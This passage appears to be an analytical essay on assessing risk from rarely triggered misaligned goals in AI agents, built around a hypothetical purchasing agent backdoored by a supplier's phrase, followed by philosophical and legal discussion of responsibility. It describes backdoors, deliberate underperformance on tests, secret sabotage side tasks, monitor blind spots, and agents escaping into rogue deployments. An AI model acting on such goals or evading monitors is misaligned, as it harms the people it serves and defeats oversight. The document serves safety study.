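Google DeepMind takes roughly this approach. In version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, it looks for the point at which a model's reasoning about means and ends becomes good enough that the model could undermine human control if nobody had taken precautions. Google DeepMind called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months later, still describes the approach as exploratory.

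Showing that a model is unable to cause harm would not work for the purchasing company, because scoring an offer too high and writing a plausible reason takes no more skill than the agent's ordinary work. This approach suits harms that require unusual ability, such as a model copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there, but only until models have that ability. After that, the developer needs evidence about goals or precautions. The approach also depends on measuring ability well, and a model could spoil the measurement by deliberately doing badly.

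### Showing that a fragment is rare, isolated and weak

The company can sample tenders to put an upper limit on how often the phrase appears. But it has to consider the tenders it might receive as well as those it receives now, since the salesman can make the phrase a hundred times more common without changing the model.

Isolation means that a biased award does not lead to others. If the company knows the phrase, it can test this by triggering a biased award, giving everything the agent wrote during that task to fresh copies working on other tenders, and counting how many of those copies make biased awards. Suppose the output of one biased award normally reaches 50 later tenders, and none of 3,000 test tenders ends in a biased award. By the rule of three, the chance of passing the bias on to any one tender is at most one in a thousand. Each biased award then leads to at most 0.05 others,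 so spread adds no more than about 5% to the total number of biased awards.

The company can't do this for a fragment it hasn't found. It could plant a different trigger in a copy of the agent and see whether the planted goal spreads through the same templates and notes. That would test the filing system more than the unknown fragment, but whether a goal can spread depends a good deal on that system. Redwood Research objected that most of Anthropic's April assessment never considered a goal spreading during deployment, which is a gap in the evidence for isolation.

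A weak fragment may still have all of the model's abilities, though the word "fragment" suggests otherwise. If the agent can negotiate well for the company, it can presumably negotiate well for the supplier once the phrase appears. A fragment can be weak because it has few permissions or few good opportunities, or because its aim is so narrow that it stops at inflating a score. To check whether the aim is that narrow, the company could put the triggered agent in a test environment, let it sign contracts, and see whether it uses that power for the supplier.

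### Adding up the computations

The third claim allows some misconduct as long as the total harm is low, but it can still be hard to show by sampling. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a day. If each biased award costs $5,000, that allows one biased award every five days, or one in 50 million tenders. To show by sampling that the rate is no higher, the company would need 150 million clean runs, which is 15 days of the agent's entire workload, and somebody would have to judge every recommendation.

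The average also depends heavily on a few large cases. In an earlier example, ten of each day's tenders were for huge contracts on which a biased award would cost $5 million. If people checked all 3,650 of those over a year and found nothing wrong, the true rate of biased awards could still be as high as about 0.08% by the rule of three. That is an expected loss of up to $41,000 a day, nearly as much as the phrase costs on all the ordinary tenders. A year of checks is therefore too short to support a strong claim about the contracts that matter most.

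If the company already has people check every huge contract, keeping those checks would be better than relying on what they found last year. The claim would then be about what happens when the agent misbehaves rather than how often it does.

### Catching harm in time

To test the fourth claim, the company can write 300 biased recommendations, mix them with the agent's real ones, and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch all 300, the miss rate for recommendations like these is probably below 1%. The company can run this test without knowing the phrase, or even whether the agent has a goal, but it has to know what a biased recommendation looks like. The result is also little evidence of how well reviewers would catch kinds of misconduct that the company didn't think to include.

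Reviewers also have to detect the bias quickly. Suppose they read 1% of recommendations and recognize a biased one, despite the agent's plausible reasons, one time in ten. They will then catch one biased award in a thousand, so the first detection will come after an average of 100 days, when biased awards have cost the company $5 million. If the company can cancel awards only within 30 days, it can recover at most the last 300, or $1.5 million.

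Some developers' plans depend on a similar premise at a much larger scale. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes a strategy called Bumpers. Its key hypothesis is that if an early, broadly capable AI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm happens. According to the essay, the misalignment might not be discovered until after deployment. Late discovery is more likely if the goal has a narrow trigger, because the goal may not appear until the system is in use.

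### From the pilot report to the April update

Anthropic's published assessments relied mainly on one kind of argument at first and gradually added others. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. Most of the evidence dated from no later than 20 August 2025. Anthropic (2025) let METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team read the passages removed from the public version.

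The February 2026 *Risk Report* reached almost the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic arranged the argument in four steps:

1. Earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited context-dependent misalignment.
3. The model was not able to undermine that assessment.
4. It had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and to carry out long tasks.

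Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model begins with the same first three steps. The February report mainly considers a model with a dangerous goal that motivates it consistently, across a wide range of ordinary interactions. It also mentions models that pursue such a goal only occasionally, but the third step gives little protection against them, because a fragment that is inactive during the assessment doesn't have to fool the assessors as a consistently motivated model would.

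In the April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers three explanations for why the audit found no coherent misaligned goals. The model might have no dangerous tendencies beyond the problems Anthropic already knew about, it might have hidden them, or the audit might not have brought them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic uses the model's poor secret-keeping as evidence against the second explanation. In one test, an investigating agent tried to extract a password over long conversations, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret. In SHADE-Arena, when Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning, it completed secret side tasks undetected in about 3.8% of cases, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose, but thinks this is unlikely. These results are reasonable evidence against a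 goal the model would have to conceal continuously, but they have little bearing on the third explanation, in which the model had nothing to conceal during the audit.

Anthropic relies mainly on its pilot, a trial period of internal use, to argue against that explanation. A goal triggered by real use can appear in a pilot, which is a clear advantage over an audit. Anthropic also thinks its internal work includes opportunities for all the kinds of harm it considered. In addition to the pilot, it repeated some audits while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its tendencies to deceive or seek power changed little.

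But a pilot only covers the situations that come up in it. Anthropic admits that real use may be less varied and less hostile than its tests. It thinks the remaining risk comes mainly from changes in how the company uses the model, such as adding a tool that brings out behaviour nobody had seen.

In one of Anthropic's own exercises, researchers trained a test model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked in several sessions with the same external memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behaviour. The pilot would also have missed it, because Anthropic's staff did not then use the model in a way that triggered it. For the same reason, such a model would have done no harm at the time, but it could have started to once someone introduced a new memory tool.

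Monitoring caught the test model when it misbehaved, and the software that checks training data flagged the data that had taught it to do so. Anthropic counts its earlier exercises as successes, although in one of them an automated audit working alone found only seven of ten planted behaviours. Only one of the major exercises included a serious effort to make the behaviour hard to find.

For rare goals, then, much of the April argument rests on the deployed system, and it is only as good as the monitoring. Anthropic's main monitor reads records of the model's work after the fact, and people examine about 50 of the most concerning records a week. The results of Anthropic's tests were mixed:

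- Mythos Preview succeeded at 69 secret side tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench, and the current monitor flagged 93% of them.
- A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitor. It caught 14 of 15 attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the best strategy a person had found.
- The full process brought four of five staged attacks to a researcher's attention.
- In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of monitoring flagged both, but the second filtered them out.

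Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to know the monitor's weak points, or to exploit them if it does. It acknowledges that this argument relies significantly on secrecy, and is weaker if a skilled person planted the goal through the training data, since that person could include instructions for evading the monitor. Anthropic considers such an attack very unlikely. The company with the purchasing agent might be less confident, because a supplier has an obvious motive to plant a goal.

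### The August decomposition

In August, Anthropic divided the risk into three kinds. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it likely exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive or context-dependent, and the report considers it where it is severe, meaning that it could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe. The risk from each kind is then a product:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

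Anthropic argues for most of these numbers in separate claims, in words rather than figures:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by expected harm | (included on the left) | Low |

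The scheme combines the earlier attributions. It defines misalignment as a property of a computation and adds up expected harm, as the third claim does. The case against pervasive misalignment is mostly about the whole model, and the last column is about the deployed system. Anthropic judges that the likelihood and harm of a rare goal are together low, but it doesn't separately estimate how likely such a goal is to exist.

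A good audit can raise the calculated risk, even though the purchasing company is better off for knowing what it finds. Before anyone finds a trigger phrase, the company might estimate a 1% chance of a bias that costs $18 million a year, and record an expected annual loss of $180,000. Once someone finds the phrase, the chance is 100%, and the company has to prevent 99% of the loss to get back to $180,000. If the developer treats the earlier figure as a target, it has a reason not to search thoroughly.

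Anthropic's arguments about context-dependent misalignment largely repeat its arguments about pervasive misalignment, with less confidence. It argues that earlier models showed no severe cases, that training seems unlikely to produce them, and that the assessment would have had some chance of finding them. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably true for now but finds the arguments weak, saying they mostly amount to "our experience suggests this". The point about capability is the most useful for a rare goal because it doesn't depend on whether the trigger ever came up in testing, though it will become weaker as models improve.

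Thezvi accepts that severe pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, but rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm if such misalignment went unnoticed. A goal that is active on most inputs and still unknown must already have got past the people and software looking for it, so one shouldn't expect them to stop it later.

This objection is weaker for a narrow goal. If the phrase never appeared during the audit, the agent passed without deceiving anyone, so the company can't infer from the result how well the agent would evade reviewers when the phrase does appear. The company can consistently believe that an audit would miss the bias and that its reviewers would catch it.

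Anthropic acknowledges that many of the August claims depend on one other, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act against their overseers without leaving signs. Together the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates it as low rather than very low because of the uncertainty. Thezvi agrees with that adjustment but is less convinced that the eight routes are sufficient, because the dangers a developer has listed and prepared for aren't a fair sample of the unexpected ones. A rare goal could easily be directed at something nobody thought to list.

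### Would a harmful model try more than once?

Anthropic supports the low figure for unprevented harm with a four-step argument. The argument applies to harm that arises from internal use and that the company can reverse. It does not cover a model that quietly does poor work.

1. A model that attempts the harm is likely to attempt it several times.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where monitors can see them.
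3. The monitors will probably detect at least one.
4. The company will then find the cause and prevent or reverse the harm.

This works well for the purchasing agent, which makes ten attempts a day. Even reviewers who catch only one biased award in a thousand will probably find one within a year. It works less well for a goal the model can achieve on a single rare occasion.

The April update gives a calculation in support of the first step. Suppose a model gets n good opportunities and takes each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it acts exactly once is

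n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability that the model acts exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So whatever rate the model uses, there is at least a 63% chance that it either never acts or acts at least twice. Anthropic adds that the real figure should be higher, because a model is unlikely to hit the best rate exactly.

The calculation is right but doesn't support the first step, because the 63% includes models that never act. At the rate that gives this figure, the model never acts in about 37% of cases, acts once in 37%, and acts more than once in 26%. Among the models that act at all, only 42% act again. If λ is the number of attempts one should expect over the period, and opportunities are numerous, then

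chance of a second attempt, given a first = 1 − λ/(e^λ − 1)

| Expected attempts in the period | Chance of a second attempt, given a first |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% |

After a first attempt, a second in the same year is more likely than not only if the expected number of attempts per year is about 1.26 or more. If the purchasing agent's trigger turned up once in ten years on average, a company that had seen one attempt would have a 5% chance of seeing another that year. A defender of Anthropic's argument could reply that the company probably wouldn't see a first attempt that year either. That is a good reply, but it relies on the goal being rare and doesn't show that the company would catch it. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends on how much one success would cost. At $5,000 the risk hardly matters, but at $5 million the expected loss is still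 around $500,000 a year.

Anthropic makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's weights or instructions in a way that discourages further attacks. The same exception should cover any goal that can be achieved with one success. For example, an agent whose goal is to win one particular contract for the supplier has no reason to try again after winning it.

A single occasion can still involve many actions. Anthropic expects that a model copying itself to an outside server would have to take several highly suspicious steps, and that corrupting a future model's training data would take more material than one session could produce. If an attack takes 20 steps and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each, it has an 88% chance of noticing at least one. This is a better argument than the one about repeated attempts, but it applies only to long attacks, and the purchasing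 agent can give away a $5 million contract by changing one score.

The second and third steps need monitors whose failures are reasonably independent across attempts. If a monitor has an even chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about one in a thousand. But if there is a 20% chance that it can't recognise this kind of misconduct at all, there is at least a 20% chance that the company sees nothing, however often the model tries. The attack strategy that the monitor almost never caught shows that such blind spots exist, though a model might not find them.

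Thezvi points out that Claude had unintended internet access during evaluations, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later, large review prompted by events at OpenAI. These cases don't directly test the monitoring of everyday internal work, which, according to the April update, did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores). But that gap in coverage supports a narrower version of the objection, since the second step assumes that the attempts happen where there is monitoring.

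A developer can also detect an attempt without understanding it. Thezvi doubts that dangerous misconduct would look different from the kinds developers already see and tolerate. Anthropic wrote in April that it was less likely to investigate failures that were rarer and had no clear path to a major incident, and that it had not evaluated how good its follow-up investigations were. Those priorities are sensible for a busy company, but the first sign of a rare goal is likely to be a rare failure that doesn't seem important. In the purchasing example, a reviewer might find one biased award, assume that the agent made a mistake, and correct it. The company would save $5,000 but still lose the rest, because the phrase would continue to bias other awards.

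If the harm is irreversible, somebody has to stop the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact can't do this, and relies more on security measures and software that blocks actions. As of April, it had not tested the blocking software and restricted environments for its most autonomous internal agents against the routes to catastrophe it was assessing. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards. The August report argues that irreversible harm would most likely come from a model escaping or setting up hidden copies of itself inside the company, and that the company would probably contain either. But Thezvi sees no reason to presume that the escape of Anthropic's most capable internal model would turn out well.

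The argument from repeated attempts therefore may not cover a goal that needs only one rare occasion, though the other precautions still might. A developer could cover such a goal by requiring approval before any single action that would be both harmful and hard to reverse. At the purchasing company, a person would approve each of the ten huge contracts a day, whether or not anyone has ever seen the agent favour a supplier.

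### METR's assessment of several companies

An outside assessor can also start with the deployed system, without specifying an owner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

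METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it. This is compatible with Anthropic's low ratings, since a small rogue deployment could begin and end without contributing to a catastrophe. The assessments sound quite different partly because METR asked what was plausible, while Anthropic estimated how likely a severe outcome was.

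METR's conclusion does not require a coherent agent that wants to escape, because a motive can be plausible without being constant. For the same reason, a clean audit of motives would do little to change the conclusion unless it could rule out rare ones. The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on means, so, as with Google DeepMind's approach, it covers every fragment in the model but stops holding as capabilities grow. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

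The assessment was a pilot, and METR acknowledges its limits. Companies could leave silently at any point before approving the use of their private information, and could redact or anonymise details. In some cases, METR held back an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusion. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers of the published report can't tell whether a withheld detail would have helped assess a particular rare trigger.

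### When the evidence fails together

All of these assessments combine several kinds of evidence, and it isn't obvious how much each kind adds. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that researchers can't directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because they can't safely put it where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and test models with planted goals, and judge how relevant each is. The results are hard to combine because they usually aren't independent.

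For example, if the purchasing agent's trigger phrase appears in none of the material examined, the company learns no more from a clean audit, a clean trial and a clean search of the training data together than from any one of them alone.

Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". The test model with the memory file gives this some support, because the audit missed its behaviour but the monitors of training data and of use caught it. That is only one case, and the researchers had taught the behaviour with data that looked suspicious. A goal that arose by accident from harmless-looking examples might get past both the audit and the training monitor. The company would then depend on whoever is watching when the trigger appears.

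## Can a whole system be responsible for a fragment's goal?

Suppose a firm loses a contract because of the phrase and complains. The purchasing company replies that its agent is honest and only a fragment of it is corrupt. Philosophers and courts have disagreed for decades about when this kind of excuse works for people.

### Expressing a value and answering for an act

The distinction between attributability and accountability comes from Gary Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, he was responding to Susan Wolf's criticism of "real self" theories, on which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from what they really value. Wolf objected that someone's values might be the product of a traumatic childhood. We could still attribute a cruel act to that person's real self, but she thought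 blame also required that the person had been able to form better values.

Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than attributing acts to selves, but he denied that such attributions are superficial, because an act that comes from someone's values shows something important about what they stand for. Holding someone accountable also involves demanding better conduct and treating them adversely if they fall short. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy describes accountability in terms of whether sanctions would be fair. A man raised in squalor may be cruel because of values that are really his, yet it might be unfair to hold him fully accountable.

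Both kinds of responsibility differ from causing something. Someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it. The purchasing agent's weights help cause every biased award, but a bug in the scoring software could do the same without being corrupt.

On Watson's account, accountability requires correct attribution, though attribution alone isn't enough. The company's excuse therefore matters for both attribution and accountability. If the goal isn't the model's own, the model can't be accountable for it in Watson's sense, however fair the sanctions might otherwise be.

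### When is a goal one's own?

Harry Frankfurt's version of the real-self view uses desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. If his craving leads him to take the drug, he acts against his will, whereas an addict who is glad of his craving acts on a desire he endorses. Watson objected in an earlier paper that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and nothing about it makes it more truly the person's own. He based his account on what the person values instead.

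A rarely triggered goal could fail either test. Suppose the purchasing agent ordinarily ranks offers fairly, refuses when an employee asks it to skew a score, and criticises favouritism in reports it reviews. If this behaviour reflects its values, the bias conflicts with them. And if those values do not influence the scoring once the phrase appears, the agent resembles the reluctant addict.

Rarity alone doesn't show that a goal isn't the agent's own. A cashier who steals only when the camera is off may fully endorse stealing, and may also approve of his own caution. It would count against ownership if the goal conflicted with the agent's values and those values couldn't control it. That could also be true of a goal that is active in half of all tasks.

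It is also hard to know what a model endorses. Its statement that favouritism is wrong is another output of the same training, and may have little influence on its scoring. This resembles Watson's objection to Frankfurt, except that the company can test the influence by changing what the agent reads. The model's answer might also change when the phrase is present. If the agent defends the supplier's cause whenever it reads the phrase, there are two sets of apparent values, and we would have to decide which set belongs to the model before applying the endorsement test.

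Other theories of responsibility put less weight on endorsement. For attributionists, it is usually enough that an act reflects the agent's evaluative judgments. The triggered agent might meet this condition if it treats the supplier's profit as more important than a fair result, even if it would reject that judgment at any other time.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that someone is responsible for an act if the process that actually leads to it is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons, including some moral ones. The company could put the phrase in a test tender and add reasons against favouring the supplier, such as a warning that a hospital will run short of medicine. If the agent adjusts its scores to avoid detection but ignores every moral consideration, the process responds to too narrow a range of reasons to meet this standard. If the agent stops favouring the supplier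 when reminded about fair dealing, the process responds to at least one moral reason, but the company would still need to show that the process is the agent's own.

### One person or several?

The closest human case is dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. A patient has two or more distinct personality states, often called alters, that repeatedly take control of behaviour, and has memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. Some experts doubt that the disorder exists, but American courts have had to decide what to do with defendants diagnosed with it. In *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke describe three cases in which courts looked at different parts of the defendant.

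- Robin Grimsley faced a charge of drunk driving and said that an alter called Jennifer had been in control. The court held her responsible because the personality driving the car was conscious and acting voluntarily.
- A woman named Denny-Shaffer took a newborn baby from a hospital and carried it to another state. An appeals court ruled that the trial court had been wrong to consider only the alters who knew about the crime and ignore evidence that the host, or dominant, personality did not. It sent the case back.
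- In the Rodrigues case, the court required an examination of every personality, but did not explain what to do if some were guilty and others innocent.

Under the Grimsley approach, we would judge the purchasing agent by what it could understand and control during a biased task. Under the Denny-Shaffer approach, we would judge the assistant that does the ordinary work, and would probably find it innocent.

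The legal scholar Elyn Saks argues for excusing many of these defendants. In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), which she wrote with Behnke's help, she proposes that a person with the disorder is not responsible unless every alter acquiesced in the crime, either by taking part or by failing to prevent it when it could. Her most ambitious argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alters can be persons. Some are rational, use language, are conscious of themselves and meet the other conditions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett sets for being a person. They lack separate bodies, but psychology may matter more than the body for personal identity.
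2. Punishing the body punishes every alter in it.
3. It is better to let ten guilty people go than to jail one innocent person.
4. So the law should excuse the defendant if any alter was innocent.

Saks argues that the result would be similar if alters were only like persons. She also argues that even if alters are fragments of one deeply divided person, a crime may not involve important parts of that person, and so may not represent the whole. The law already excuses some sleepwalkers and people acting on suggestions made under hypnosis. This argument is the closest to the purchasing company's excuse, and it is mostly about control and endorsement.

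Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reject the claim that alters are separate persons. They argue that Dennett's conditions distinguish persons from plants and animals but can't be used to count persons. For example, Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens both meet the conditions, but they are one man. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke propose that alters are parts of one person if they share a body and brain and have chains of memory that lead back to the same experiences.

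They also deny that a person needs a continuous personality. If a heroin addict has a religious conversion and changes almost completely, he can still inherit under his grandfather's will and is still guilty of his earlier crimes. Otherwise criminals could plan to escape punishment by changing their personalities. Identity doesn't require control over one's other states either, since nobody can control what they did yesterday. Once a court concludes that there is only one person, it can ask as usual whether that person understood and controlled what they were doing at the time, without treating how divided they were as a separate excuse.

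Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews also think there is one person, but reach nearly the opposite verdict. Their *Delusion, dissociation and identity* calls the multiple-persons view metaphysically extravagant and places the burden of proof on its defenders. Their *Identity, control and responsibility* (2002) argues that the disorder deludes patients and deprives them of the autonomy and self-control that responsibility requires, so a patient with the disorder's usual features isn't responsible. Maiese's *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility* (2017) takes a position in between. She sees the patient as one person whose ability to exercise autonomy has eroded, but who still has the underlying capacity and is therefore "weakly responsible".

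| Position | Premise about persons | Premise about control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saks, alters as persons | Each alter may be a person | An innocent alter did not take part and could not prevent the crime | Excuse unless all alters acquiesced |
| Saks, alters as fragments | There is one divided person | The decision leaves out important parts of that person | Excuse in many cases |
| Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke | There is one person | The person may have understood and controlled the act | Responsible unless an ordinary defence applies |
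| Kennett and Matthews | There is one person | The disorder removes autonomy and self-control | Not responsible |
| Maiese | There is one person | Control is eroded, but the capacity remains | Weakly responsible |

The last three positions share a premise about persons but reach three different verdicts, so they must disagree about something other than the number of persons. Similarly, proving that the purchasing agent's goal belongs to the whole model would not settle whether the model could be responsible for it.

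### How much carries over to a model?

Having only one set of weights does not show that a model is only one agent, even if we treat the weights as its brain. Matthews points out in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID* (2003) that a shared brain is what makes human cases of dissociative identity disorder (DID) puzzling, so it can't resolve the puzzle. He was criticising an earlier argument that a shared brain means a single agent, from Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000).

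Matthews argues against the appeal to memory by imagining a boy called Gaz. In 1996, surgeons divide Gaz's brain and put the two halves into different bodies. Both resulting people remember Gaz's first day at school, yet they are clearly two people. Matthews also thinks that a few shared memories are not enough to make two alters one person. He cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that identity requires at least half as many psychological connections over any day as hold in nearly everyone's life.

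Copies of a language model are more like Gaz than like a patient. Thousands of copies of the purchasing agent may be running at once, with the same training but no knowledge of each other's tasks. Other companies may use the same weights. The copies therefore share a dormant response to the phrase, but this doesn't show that they form one agent that could answer for what any of them did.

The question of control carries over better because the company can test it. It can check whether the agent still follows its rule about fair scoring when the phrase is present, and whether it corrects itself when shown the inflated score. The agent's honest behaviour in other tasks can't stop the bias in this one, just as an unaware alter can't stop a crime. But on Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's approach, that wouldn't matter if the system could control its scoring during the biased task.

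Saks's worry about punishing the innocent is harder to apply to the agent. If the company withdraws it, the company gives up 9,999,990 honest recommendations a day, which is a large loss. But the withdrawal would be unfair to the honest assistant only if the assistant had interests that could be harmed, and whether AI models have interests is in dispute. If it has none, the unfairness on which much of Saks's argument rests is absent.

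### When the whole answers for what no part intended

So far, the question has been whether a whole can disown something that one part wants. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible as an agent in its own right, even for a decision that most of its members would have rejected. For example, a three-person committee's decision can differ from its members' views when its rule is to give a firm the contract only if the firm is both cheap and reliable.

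| | Is it cheap? | Is it reliable? | Should it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on price and reliability and then applies its rule, the firm wins the contract, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. To find the group's view on the contract, we have to know how the group forms its decisions, because counting its members' views isn't enough.

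List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, understands enough to judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. They argue that an organised group can meet these conditions. Holding the group responsible doesn't excuse its members for what they did within it. Without group responsibility, people could organise themselves so that harm results and nobody is sufficiently at fault to answer for it.

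The purchasing agent has the opposite problem, since the fragment has a goal that the rest of the model lacks. A closer comparison would be a firm with one employee who takes bribes. The firm is still partly responsible even if its other employees are honest, especially if it could have checked his work. But the rest of a language model doesn't supervise the fragment the way a firm can supervise an employee. Most of the checks are outside the model, in the filters, logs and reviewers that the company has chosen.

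List and Pettit's argument therefore gives more support to holding the company responsible than to holding the model responsible. The company has people who can understand a complaint and change the procedures in response. Their worry about gaps in responsibility also applies, since nobody can fine, question or dismiss a persona.

### Blame and prevention

Blame may require a moral agent, and it isn't clear that any AI model is one. Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) connects blame with resentment and similar attitudes, which express a demand that others treat us with due regard. Someone who injures us by accident is excused because the injury didn't show a lack of regard. Small children are exempt because we can't reasonably make the full demand of them. Philosophers who follow Strawson could consider language models exempt too. In that case, the whole model would be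 no more blameworthy than the fragment, and the company wouldn't need the fragment excuse to protect the model from blame.

We can exempt something from blame and still intervene. Strawson says that we take an "objective attitude" towards those who are exempt and may regard them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Developers already treat models this way, and they can do so without taking a view on whether a model deserves anything.

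Some philosophers have tried to explain responsibility in terms of prevention. Moritz Schlick held that asking who is responsible means asking where to apply a motive, such as a punishment or reward, to change future conduct. J. J. C. Smart similarly connected responsibility with whether someone would have acted otherwise if given a motive. R. Jay Wallace objects that this approach leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is about the past and directed at the wrongdoer. Critics also worry that the approach could justify treating an innocent person as guilty whenever that had good effects.

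These are serious objections to a theory of blame, but they matter less when the company only wants to prevent the next biased award. It can remove a phrase from incoming tenders or restrict the agent's permissions even if the agent doesn't respond to motives. Forward-looking responsibility of this kind requires only that somebody can change or contain the thing held responsible. The model and the deployed system both qualify, but a persona qualifies only if the company can act on it separately.

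The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* stresses that when we hold people to account, we must consider their capacities at that time as well as when they acted, and be ready to listen to their answer. The company's agent may know nothing about why it inflated the score if it is questioned without the phrase, and may produce another plausible justification if the company puts the phrase back. Neither conversation is much like hearing from someone who remembers the act, understands the complaint and can speak honestly about it.

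The company and the developer can give such an answer. Matthews adds in a note that even patients who aren't responsible for a crime have a responsibility to address their condition once they know it could be harmful. A purchasing agent can't arrange its own treatment, so that duty falls on the people who run it. Once they have seen a biased award recur, they can't reasonably treat the next one as a surprise. Whether they owe compensation is a legal question.

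### Treating the goal as the system's own

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also consider sceptics who think that personal identity is an incoherent idea. They reply that the law would then have to make its own categories, and that it would have an obvious reason to group all the alters in one body together, since nobody can punish or confine one of them without the others. The grouping would be objectionable if the alters really were different people, but a sceptic can't claim that they are.

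An assessor could argue along the same lines:

1. The decision is about whether to release, restrict or withdraw the model, and whatever the assessor decides will apply to every fragment in it.
2. The model can cause the harm whenever the trigger appears, whoever owns the goal.
3. The purpose is to prevent harm, so nobody has to deserve blame.
4. The assessor may therefore count the goal as the model's for this decision, without settling who really has it.

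This seems right for a release decision, but it is less compelling where the company can act on something smaller than the model. A company may be able to block the phrase and keep the agent working, whereas nobody can imprison Jennifer without also imprisoning Robin. When the company has that option, the deployed system may be a more useful owner than the model, since the company is deciding what to put around the model.

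The most serious objection is that a convenient fiction can misdirect an investigation. Suppose the company's file records that the agent "wants the supplier to win". An investigator who takes this literally might search thousands of ordinary recommendations for favouritism, ask the agent about its loyalties and look for long-term plans. If the goal is active only when the phrase is present, these checks will find nothing, and the investigator may decide that the biased award was an accident before anyone has compared the biased tenders to see what they have in common.

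Matthews's criticism of the memory test has the same form. One shared memory is good evidence of an ordinary suspect's identity because we can assume thousands of other psychological connections come with it, which we can't do for a patient whose disorder has broken many of those connections. Likewise, when we say an ordinary person has a goal, we expect them to plan for it, remember it and try other means if the first attempt fails, but a fragment may do none of these things.

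Attributing the goal to a persona wouldn't avoid the problem, because every choice of owner suggests a cause that may be wrong. The investigator might look for a hidden character with a consistent personality when the agent has only learned to treat the phrase as a sign of quality.

The reply is that we can attribute a goal to the whole system without knowing what causes it. When an airline grounds an aircraft because of an unexplained fault, it treats the whole aircraft as unsafe while its engineers look for the faulty part. Similarly, the company can record that it is holding the agent back because of biased awards, and separately list the possible causes and the tests that would distinguish them. For instance, it could record that the bias recurs on every rerun of one tender, that nobody yet knows which words matter, and that nobody has checked whether the agent behaves differently with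 more permissions.

This answers the objection in principle, but people forget that a label was provisional, especially when it passes from the assessor who chose it to an engineer who only reads the summary. The label also implies something about the cause. If the agent favours the supplier because another program alters the prices before the agent reads them, the goal isn't the model's even in the practical sense, and withdrawing the model won't help. An assessor can leave the metaphysics open, but still needs evidence that what they are assessing contributes to the harm.

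## Who answers in law for harm from a rare goal?

A court also doesn't have to decide who really has the goal, because most liability rules apply to people and companies based on whether they built, changed, sold or used a system. Those roles stay the same even if the goal belongs to a persona. But a rare trigger can affect whether a company took enough care, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and what a claimant can prove.

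### When the company says the AI did it

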